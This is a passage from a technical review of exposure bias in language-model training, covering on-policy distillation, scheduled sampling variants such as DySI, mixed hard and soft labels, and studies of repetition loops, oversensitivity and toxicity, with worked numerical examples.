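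The paper's remedy gives later tokens less weight once the two models have diverged:

$$w_t=1-\frac{\sum_{k<t}|A_k|}{\sum_{k<T}|A_k|}$$

where *T* is the last position. If a text has four tokens and the advantages of the first three have sizes 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0. With a 4-billion-parameter student, this improved accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems by 6.9 percentage points after ten training steps, but by only 1.7 points once training had converged. Most of the benefit is speed.

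Wang, Yan and colleagues let the student write until it strays too far, then bring in the teacher. For each reasoning step, their method, MOTAB, computes the inverse of the step's perplexity under the teacher and compares it with a threshold:

$$\gamma=\gamma_0\,e^{-\alpha H}$$

*H* is the teacher's entropy, which is high when the teacher gives many continuations a reasonable probability. Suppose γ₀ is 0.5, α is 1 and a step scores 0.25. The step fails if the teacher puts all its probability on one continuation (*H* = 0, a threshold of 0.5) and passes if *H* is 1 (a threshold of 0.18). After a failure, the program goes back to the step where the score fell most sharply, and the teacher continues from just before it. The training text keeps the student's wrong turn, adds a transition and then gives the teacher's correction. These examples explicitly show how to recover from an error, unlike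 the early tokens of an ordinary on-policy text. Reasoning improved by about 3% on average.

### How close the text must be to the model's own

Developers often save time by letting a faster copy of the student write the training texts. The copy may store its weights in fewer bits or use weights from several updates ago, so its text differs slightly from what the student would write. Yu and colleagues measured this difference as a KL divergence per token, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and looked for the point at which training suffered. They counted a run as failed if the student ended up at least 20% further from its teacher than in a standard run.

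The difference was 0.0008 nats with standard software. Distillation into a student with 7 billion parameters still worked at 0.184 nats, over 200 times the standard difference, but failed at 0.39 nats. Two reinforcement learning algorithms failed at about 12 and 60 times the standard difference.

The advantage explains much of the contrast. Suppose the copy writes a certain token 50% of the time and the student would write it 40% of the time. If every answer earns the same reward *R*, there is nothing to learn, but the average push on the token's score is still *R* × (0.5 − 0.4), so its probability keeps rising. In distillation, once the student matches the teacher, the advantage is zero for every token regardless of which model wrote the text, so there is no further push on the scores.

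So the training text can differ somewhat from the student's current output. Some methods collect text once, from the student before training begins, and reuse it throughout. Yu and colleagues estimate the resulting difference at 0.082 nats, well within what the 7-billion-parameter student tolerated. A 1.5-billion-parameter student tolerated less. Differences of 0.36 to 0.39 nats left it more than five times as far from its teacher as a standard run did, compared with 23% further for the larger student. The mismatch also came from different sources in the two students, so size may not be the reason. The experiments did not test teacher-written text, so they cannot show where ordinary distillation would fall on this scale.

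### Hard and soft labels

Changing the target may reduce exposure bias without any text from the student. A teacher can supply a soft label, which is its full set of probabilities for the next token, or a hard label, which is one token sampled from them. Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, combined the two:

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{soft}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{hard}}$$

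Exposure bias here means the student's average divergence from its teacher on student-written prefixes, minus its average divergence on teacher-written prefixes. Adding hard labels increased the divergence on teacher-written prefixes but reduced exposure bias by a larger amount, so the divergence on student-written prefixes fell.

Their explanation is that some tokens matter much more than others. Writing "−" for "+" can ruin a derivation, while writing "great" for "excellent" changes little. If the teacher assigns "+" a probability of 0.98 and the sampled token is "+", mixing the hard and soft labels equally raises the target to 0.99 and halves the probability of a mistake. For words like "excellent", the soft label preserves alternatives such as "great". One version of the method therefore sets λ, the weight on the soft label, to one minus the teacher's highest probability, so that hard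 labels dominate when that probability is high.

This explanation is incomplete. With the usual divergence, hard labels average out to the teacher's probabilities, since the teacher would sample "−" 2% of the time. Given unlimited data and a student able to match the teacher exactly, the mixture would therefore produce the same model as soft labels alone. The advantage must come from limited data, limited capacity or the course of training, and it could shrink as those change.

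Mixing hard and soft labels raised accuracy when a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned from a 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 52.45% with hard labels, 51.87% with soft labels, 53.56% with a fixed mixture and 55.16% with the best adaptive version. The fixed mixture also beat on-policy distillation by 1.43% on average, and each training step was 9.7 times faster. Mixed labels also improved on-policy distillation when applied to student-written text, so the choice of label and the choice of prefix each seem to contribute separately.

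## Testing whether these methods reduce repetition, oversensitivity and toxicity

Most studies of these training methods report task scores, such as BLEU or accuracy on mathematics problems. Lin and colleagues also tested DySI, a 2023 variant of scheduled sampling, for repetition, oversensitivity and toxicity. More recent studies of on-policy distillation measured how often models loop before and after training, and most found that looping became more common.

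### How DySI trains a model

DySI stands for Dynamic Scheduled Sampling with Imitation Loss. Like other versions of scheduled sampling for transformers, it makes one pass over the true text and a second over a mixture of true and predicted tokens. The program picks the positions to replace at random and inserts the model's most likely token from the first pass. For a text of *T* tokens, the number of replacements is

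$$N\sim\beta\cdot U(0,\ \text{Acc}\times T)$$

where Acc is the share of tokens the model predicted correctly, *U* picks any number in the range with equal probability, and β is a setting between 0 and 1. Ordinary scheduled sampling follows a timetable that developers have to tune for each task. DySI adds more of the model's own tokens as its predictions improve.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the model predicts 40% of a 200-token text correctly. The program replaces between 0 and 40 tokens, or 20 on average. 40% of these replacements change nothing, because the model's token was the right one, so only about 12 tokens, or 6% of the text, change. With β at 0.5, the average share of tokens changed never exceeds 6.25%, whatever the model's accuracy.

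In the second pass, the model reads the mixed text, and training minimises

$$L=-\sum_{t}\log P_2(x_t\mid\hat x_{<t})+\alpha\sum_{t}\text{KL}\bigl(P_1(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,P_2(\cdot\mid\hat x_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the true text, x̂ is the mixed text, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the model's probabilities in the two passes. The first term is the usual loss for the true next token. The second is the imitation loss, which is zero when the model makes the same predictions from the mixed prefix as from the true one. Both passes use the same weights, but training treats the first-pass probabilities as a fixed target.

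Suppose the true text is "She opened the old window", and the program has replaced "old" with "door":

| Next token | First pass, after "She opened the old" | Second pass, after "She opened the door" |
|---|---|---|
| door | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| window | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| and | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The ordinary loss for "window" is −log 0.2, or 1.61. The divergence is 0.36, so with α at 0.5 the total loss is 1.79. Both terms take probability away from "and", even though it is a sensible continuation of "She opened the door". The ordinary loss moves that probability to "window", and the imitation loss moves most of it to a second "door".

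DySI therefore keeps the main fault of scheduled sampling, which is that the target belongs to a different prefix. It trains the model to predict as if the replacement had not happened, and so to give less weight to a recent token that doesn't fit.

In English-to-German translation, DySI raised BLEU from 29.2 to 30.1, compared with 29.5 for ordinary scheduled sampling. The second pass slows training.

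### Results on GPT-2

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, once with each training method. They gave each model the first 50 words of paragraphs it had not seen and generated 200-token continuations by nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8. They then damaged the prompts and measured how much more repetitive the continuations became, using the average percentage-point change in the shares of repeated single tokens, pairs and triples.

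The toxicity test used 203 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that had often led models to write toxic text, although the prompts themselves scored below 0.5 for toxicity. Each model wrote ten continuations per prompt, and Perspective API scored their toxicity.

| Training | Last word repeated 10 times | Last 10 words repeated | 20 words replaced | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
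| Ordinary | +30.57 | +3.30 | +0.63 | 0.358 | 13.4 |
| Scheduled sampling | +19.02 | +2.52 | +0.26 | 0.359 | 14.3 |
| DySI without imitation loss | +11.20 | +3.46 | +0.23 | 0.356 | 14.7 |
| DySI | +3.69 | +1.32 | +0.29 | 0.286 | 13.9 |

The methods had the largest effect when the last word was repeated. Replacing tokens during training greatly reduced the resulting rise in repetition, and adding the imitation loss removed most of what remained. But the methods differed much only when the damage was severe. When the last word appeared three times, repetition rose by 0.19 points with both ordinary training and DySI. When the last ten words were repeated as a phrase, DySI without the imitation loss did no better than ordinary training.

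Less repetition did not always mean a good continuation. After a prompt that began "By 2012, she" and ended in a long run of "was", the ordinary model kept repeating text about an Australian equestrian champion. DySI's model wrote "to competition were underway, was placed third", which is still ungrammatical.

Lin and colleagues also used MAUVE, a measure that Krishna Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 to compare two collections of text. A language model turns every text into an embedding, and a clustering program sorts the embeddings into groups. Let *P* be the shares of the human texts that fall into each group and *Q* the shares of the model's texts. MAUVE mixes the two,

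$$R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$$

and plots a point for each value of λ between 0 and 1:

$$\bigl(e^{-c\,\text{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\ e^{-c\,\text{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\bigr)$$

The constant *c* is usually 5, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. The first coordinate drops when the model writes texts unlike anything people write, and the second drops when the model misses kinds of text that people write. If human texts split evenly between two groups and the model's texts split 90% to 10%, the point at λ = 0.5 is about (0.56, 0.65), compared with (1, 1) for identical collections. Lin and colleagues scale the area so that a perfect match scores 100.

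With undamaged prompts, the match to human text averaged 71.88 for ordinary training, 72.46 for scheduled sampling and 73.08 for DySI over three rounds of sampling. The standard deviations were 9.48, 2.76 and 3.64, so the differences between the averages are little evidence that any method is better. Lin and colleagues interpret the smaller standard deviations as a sign of consistency. But with only three rounds per method, a difference in standard deviation as large as the one between ordinary training and DySI would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if the scores were normally distributed.

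The methods' MAUVE scores differ much more when each model's continuations of damaged prompts are compared with its own continuations of the original prompts. With the last word repeated ten times, ordinary training scored 34.76, scheduled sampling 57.06 and DySI 92.56, so DySI's output changed much less overall. But MAUVE compares whole collections of text, so it is a poor test of whether each continuation still fits its prompt.

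### Other explanations for DySI's results

The table shows the 20% drop in toxicity only with the imitation loss. Scheduled sampling also aims to reduce exposure bias, but neither version of it changed toxicity by more than 0.002. This is a reason to doubt Lin and colleagues' conclusion that reducing exposure bias made the model less likely to follow a toxic context. The imitation loss could have reduced toxicity in another way.

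DySI might, for example, smooth the model's probabilities. In the translation tests, it raised the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 1.79 to 2.22. If these figures are in natural units, that is like going from an even choice among six tokens to one among nine. Lin and colleagues compare the imitation loss to an adaptive form of label smoothing, in which the training target spreads some probability over other tokens. A flatter distribution would make loops easier to leave and could also lower the probability of the most likely insult. A fair comparison would raise the temperature of the ordinary model until its entropy matched DySI's.

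Smoothing cannot fully explain the improvement, because the imitation loss has almost no effect unless the prefix has changed. If the program replaces no tokens, both passes receive the same text and make the same predictions, apart from any random noise in the network. The improvement therefore seems to depend on training with altered prefixes. It is unclear whether the altered tokens need to come from the model. In the original test of scheduled sampling on image captions, random tokens accounted for part of the gain. Testing DySI with random replacements would help answer this, but the experiments did not include that control.

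The model may also have learned to rely less on what came just before. Huszár predicted this for scheduled sampling, and DySI's loss rewards it directly. Such a model would be less likely to copy a repeated word or to continue a provocative prompt with abuse. It would also predict human text slightly worse, as DySI's model did. To rule out this explanation, people would need to judge whether the continuations still fit their prompts.

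It would also help to measure exposure bias directly, which Lin and colleagues did not do. Dhakal and colleagues measured it for distillation methods and found that their method, DistillLens, reduced it compared with ordinary distillation, even though the student trained only on fixed text. Measuring the four GPT-2 models in a similar way would show whether the one with the least exposure bias was also the least repetitive and the least toxic.

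The damaged prompts are also a poor substitute for a model's own mistakes. A model rarely starts a continuation by writing "was" ten times when it samples from a fairly high share of its probability mass. Loops more often begin with a plausible phrase that greedy decoding then repeats. The experiment shows that DySI helps a model recover from an unusual prefix it didn't write. The repetition results are changes from the undamaged prompt, not rates of looping, so they don't show how often the model starts a loop by itself.

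### Why word replacement is a weak test of oversensitivity

To test for oversensitivity, Lin and colleagues replaced 5, 10 or 20 words (nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs) in each prompt. They hid each word and used another language model, RoBERTa, to fill the gap with a word that fits the sentence but need not mean the same as the original. In one prompt, the emperor Nerva adopts Trajan, "a young and popular general", and RoBERTa changed "young" to "wealthy". A different continuation would be reasonable after such a change.

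The outcome measure is just as indirect, because it is again the change in repetition. If a model continued one version of a prompt with a victory and the other with a defeat, but both continuations had the same share of repeated words, the test would record no change. The differences between methods were also under half a percentage point, and scheduled sampling did as well as DySI.

The Trajan example favours DySI. The DySI model made Trajan the emperor's successor both times, while the ordinary model wrote about a title the first time and a fight the second. But both models sampled their text, so their continuations might have differed just as much if the prompt hadn't changed.

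Lin and colleagues did not test for over-representation, and their closest result comes from translation. When they compared translations with ten extra human versions of each sentence, DySI scored 74.8 and ordinary training scored 74.0. They read this as a sign of more varied translations. However, DySI was also 0.8 points ahead when they used a single human version, so the gain may just reflect better translations.

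### Loops before and after on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation is a stronger test of the exposure bias account than DySI, because the student trains on whole texts that it wrote. If the lack of such training causes loops, on-policy distillation should make them rarer. Chen and colleagues found that it did in compressed models. Besides the large reduction on MATH-500, looping on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 30% of answers to 2%, the same rate as in the uncompressed model.

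Three other teams, all training on mathematics problems, saw looping increase: Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) in *Demystifying OPD*; Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Mismatch Matters*; and Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*.

| Study | Student | Teacher | Looping before | Looping after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Compressed Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | 30% | 2% |
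| Cui and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | JustRL 1.5B | 0% | 0% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B base | Qwen3 4B | 4.2% | 38.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | A model of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters | A model of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | 16.8% | 48.4% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B | Two 7B reasoning models | near 0% | about 30–60% |

The studies define looping differently, so the rates can be compared only within a row. Chen and colleagues looked for a repeated eight-token phrase at the end of an answer. Luo and colleagues compressed the last 10,000 characters of long answers and counted an answer as repetitive if that text shrank more than tenfold. The 0% for R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B also depends on the test, since Pipis and colleagues found this model looped on 76% of contest problems under greedy decoding.

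In Luo's experiments, accuracy improved at first and repetition stayed near zero. Then, within about 30 training steps, almost every answer began to run to the length limit, repetition jumped and accuracy collapsed. This happened in all three combinations of student and teacher. A short training run might therefore look successful only because it ended before the collapse.

The problem also occurs in larger models. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports rising repetition in Intern-S2-Preview and a more severe decline in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. Intern-S2-Preview still became slightly better at its tasks, so scores can improve while the writing gets worse. Cui's looping student also went from solving 0.2% of problems to 5.4%, while 99.4% of its answers hit the length limit.

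### Why the teacher does not always correct a loop

These results occur even though the teachers rarely loop when they generate text on their own. For example, Cui's Qwen3 4B teacher had no severe repetition in its own answers. Here the teacher predicts from the student's text, so self-reinforcement affects its predictions too.

Yu and colleagues measured this by repeating phrases from the student's loops up to 16 times in a prefix. With 16 copies, the divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions was 63 times smaller. When the teacher continued natural loops by greedy decoding, it kept repeating the phrase in 93% of cases. One student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Another repeated "You are a helpful assistant", and its next-token predictions came to match the teacher's almost perfectly.

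An appendix by Pipis and colleagues reports a similar case. Their teacher, QwQ-32B, escaped from one of its student's loops, as described earlier. On another problem, they cut off the student's answer at a much later loop, after it had repeated the same mistake several times, and all of the teacher's greedy continuations from that point got stuck too.

A numerical example shows how this affects the advantage, the training signal for each token in on-policy distillation. Suppose a sound answer has 1,000 tokens with an average advantage of −0.2. Another answer starts with 200 tokens like these and then loops for 800 tokens, on which the two models nearly agree, with an average advantage of −0.01. The average for the whole answer is

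$$\frac{200\times(-0.2)+800\times(-0.01)}{1000}=-0.048$$

The looping answer scores better than the sound one on this measure. Training pushes down most of the looping answer's tokens only slightly, so it does little to help the student leave the loop. Luo and colleagues found an even stronger bias. After the collapse, repetitive tokens made up about 30% of the text, and their average advantage was four to nine times that of other tokens. As the student's text becomes more repetitive, these tokens gain more influence over the next update, which leads to more repetition.

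Cui and colleagues could see the problem before training, when they ranked the student's answers by average advantage. With JustRL as the teacher, the top answers tended to be correct and short, while with Qwen3 4B as the teacher they tended to be long and repetitive. Training then made the student produce more of whichever kind the teacher's scores favoured.

The similarity between student and teacher may explain some of this contrast. JustRL was made by applying additional reinforcement learning to its student's starting model, while the Qwen3 student was a base model without instruction tuning. In Yu's experiments, too, the closely matched pair did not collapse. But the base student was also much worse at the task, so its poor starting point could instead explain the collapse. Cui's team found that ordinary training on worked solutions before distillation reduced the collapse.

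Some of the extra length has a cause unrelated to exposure bias. Models write a special token to end an answer, and *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) traces length inflation to students and teachers that use different end tokens. If the student gives its own end token a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives that token 0.0001, the advantage is about −9.1, so the student learns not to stop. It then keeps writing after its answer is complete, which is likely to produce repetition.

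### Preventing the collapse

Several remedies for collapse in on-policy distillation limit what the student learns from its own text. Luo and colleagues add complete reference solutions to each batch and train on them with the ordinary loss, which partly returns the student to teacher forcing. They also penalise the student for moving too far from a reference model. Together, these changes stopped the collapse and improved accuracy by an average of 7.2%.

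Cui and colleagues left out answers that reached the length limit. With the same teacher, this reduced looping and raised average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points.

Yu's method, TIDE, keeps the student's text but changes the feedback. It trains only on positions where the two models disagree strongly. If the student's token has a negative advantage *a*, TIDE replaces it with

$$h(a)=2\left(e^{a/2}-1\right)$$

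which can never fall below −2. An advantage of −9.1 becomes −1.98, so a few extreme tokens can no longer dominate an update. TIDE also raises the probabilities of the teacher's 16 most likely tokens directly. Ordinary on-policy distillation can reinforce a token only after the student writes it, and the student may almost never do so. The median probability of the neglected tokens was about 0.0002, or one appearance in 5,000 attempts.

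After ordinary on-policy distillation from Qwen3 8B, a Qwen3 1.7B base model wrote responses averaging 22,395 tokens, and 65.5% of them lacked a final answer in the required format. With TIDE, responses averaged 7,294 tokens, 5.4% lacked a final answer in that format, and accuracy rose from 6.9% to 20.3%.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, but the published comparisons provide less evidence about its effect on loops. The closest to a before-and-after test is Pipis and colleagues' comparison of the two Phi-4 reasoning models, where a small amount of reinforcement learning made almost no difference to looping. When they varied the definition of a loop in four ways, the model with reinforcement learning looped slightly more each time. The comparison covers only light training in one family of models.

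They also suggest why reinforcement learning might not eliminate loops. This training roughly amounts to sampling several answers and teaching the model to imitate the best. If the right step is still too hard to learn, the model may fall back on an easy one, as a distilled student does.

Yu's study compares on-policy distillation with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same problem. Both started from the same student and used the same problems and the same number of student-written answers:

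| Student and teacher | Method | Average length in tokens | No final answer in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B base, Qwen3 8B | GRPO | 5,261 | 17.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B base, Qwen3 8B | On-policy distillation | 22,395 | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, JustRL 1.5B | GRPO | 8,048 | 1.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, JustRL 1.5B | On-policy distillation | 7,657 | 4.2% |

GRPO does not use the teacher. Both methods trained the Qwen3 student on its own text but had very different results, so what the student learned from that text clearly mattered. A looping answer that never reaches a result earns no reward for correctness under GRPO, while a teacher may assign high probability to almost every token in it. Long or badly formatted answers are only indirect signs of looping, however, because they need not repeat themselves. Without the same figures for the untrained student, it is also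 unclear whether GRPO reduced the problem or merely avoided making it worse.

Training that directly targets repetition can reduce loops in agents, which use tools over many steps. *DeLoop* (2026) uses an agent's repeated actions as a training signal. In coding tasks, it cut the share of runs in which Qwen3 8B repeated a tool call still in its context from 25.2% to 3.2%. Like Welleck's penalty on repeated phrases, the method targets the same behaviour that the test counts, so the result does not show that practice on the model's own text is enough to reduce repetition.

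### Overused words, paraphrases and toxicity

*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) comes closest to testing for over-representation after on-policy distillation. It counts 13 words associated with self-correction, including "wait", "but", "hmm" and "actually", per 1,000 characters of the student's training texts. Their frequency grew during training until it exceeded the teacher's. The texts also became longer, but length alone would not raise a rate per character.

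The study compares this with a method that trains on texts collected once from the original student. The words did not become more common in those texts, but they could not have, because the set of texts was fixed. A better test would count the words in what the two finished students write. The study also compares the student with its teacher instead of with human text, so it shows that the student used the words more often than its teacher but not how far either is from human usage. Even so, training on the model's own output increased the use of these words here, when one would hope for the opposite.

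None of these on-policy studies reports how much a model's answers change when the prompt is paraphrased, or how toxic its text is. DySI's experiments are the only direct tests of either found so far, and its oversensitivity test did not use true paraphrases. A better test of oversensitivity would give carefully checked paraphrases to two student models with the same teacher, one trained on fixed text and the other on text it generated itself. The answers would need to be long enough for an early difference to affect the text that follows.

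The results on loops suggest a possible problem for toxicity. After a student generates an insult, the teacher may also assign a high probability to more abuse, since abuse often follows abuse in human text. Its feedback would then do little to discourage further insults. A teacher with thorough safety training might instead give the next insult a very low probability and so make the student less toxic. But a student trained on polite text generated by that teacher might improve just as much, so the test would need to include such a student for comparison.
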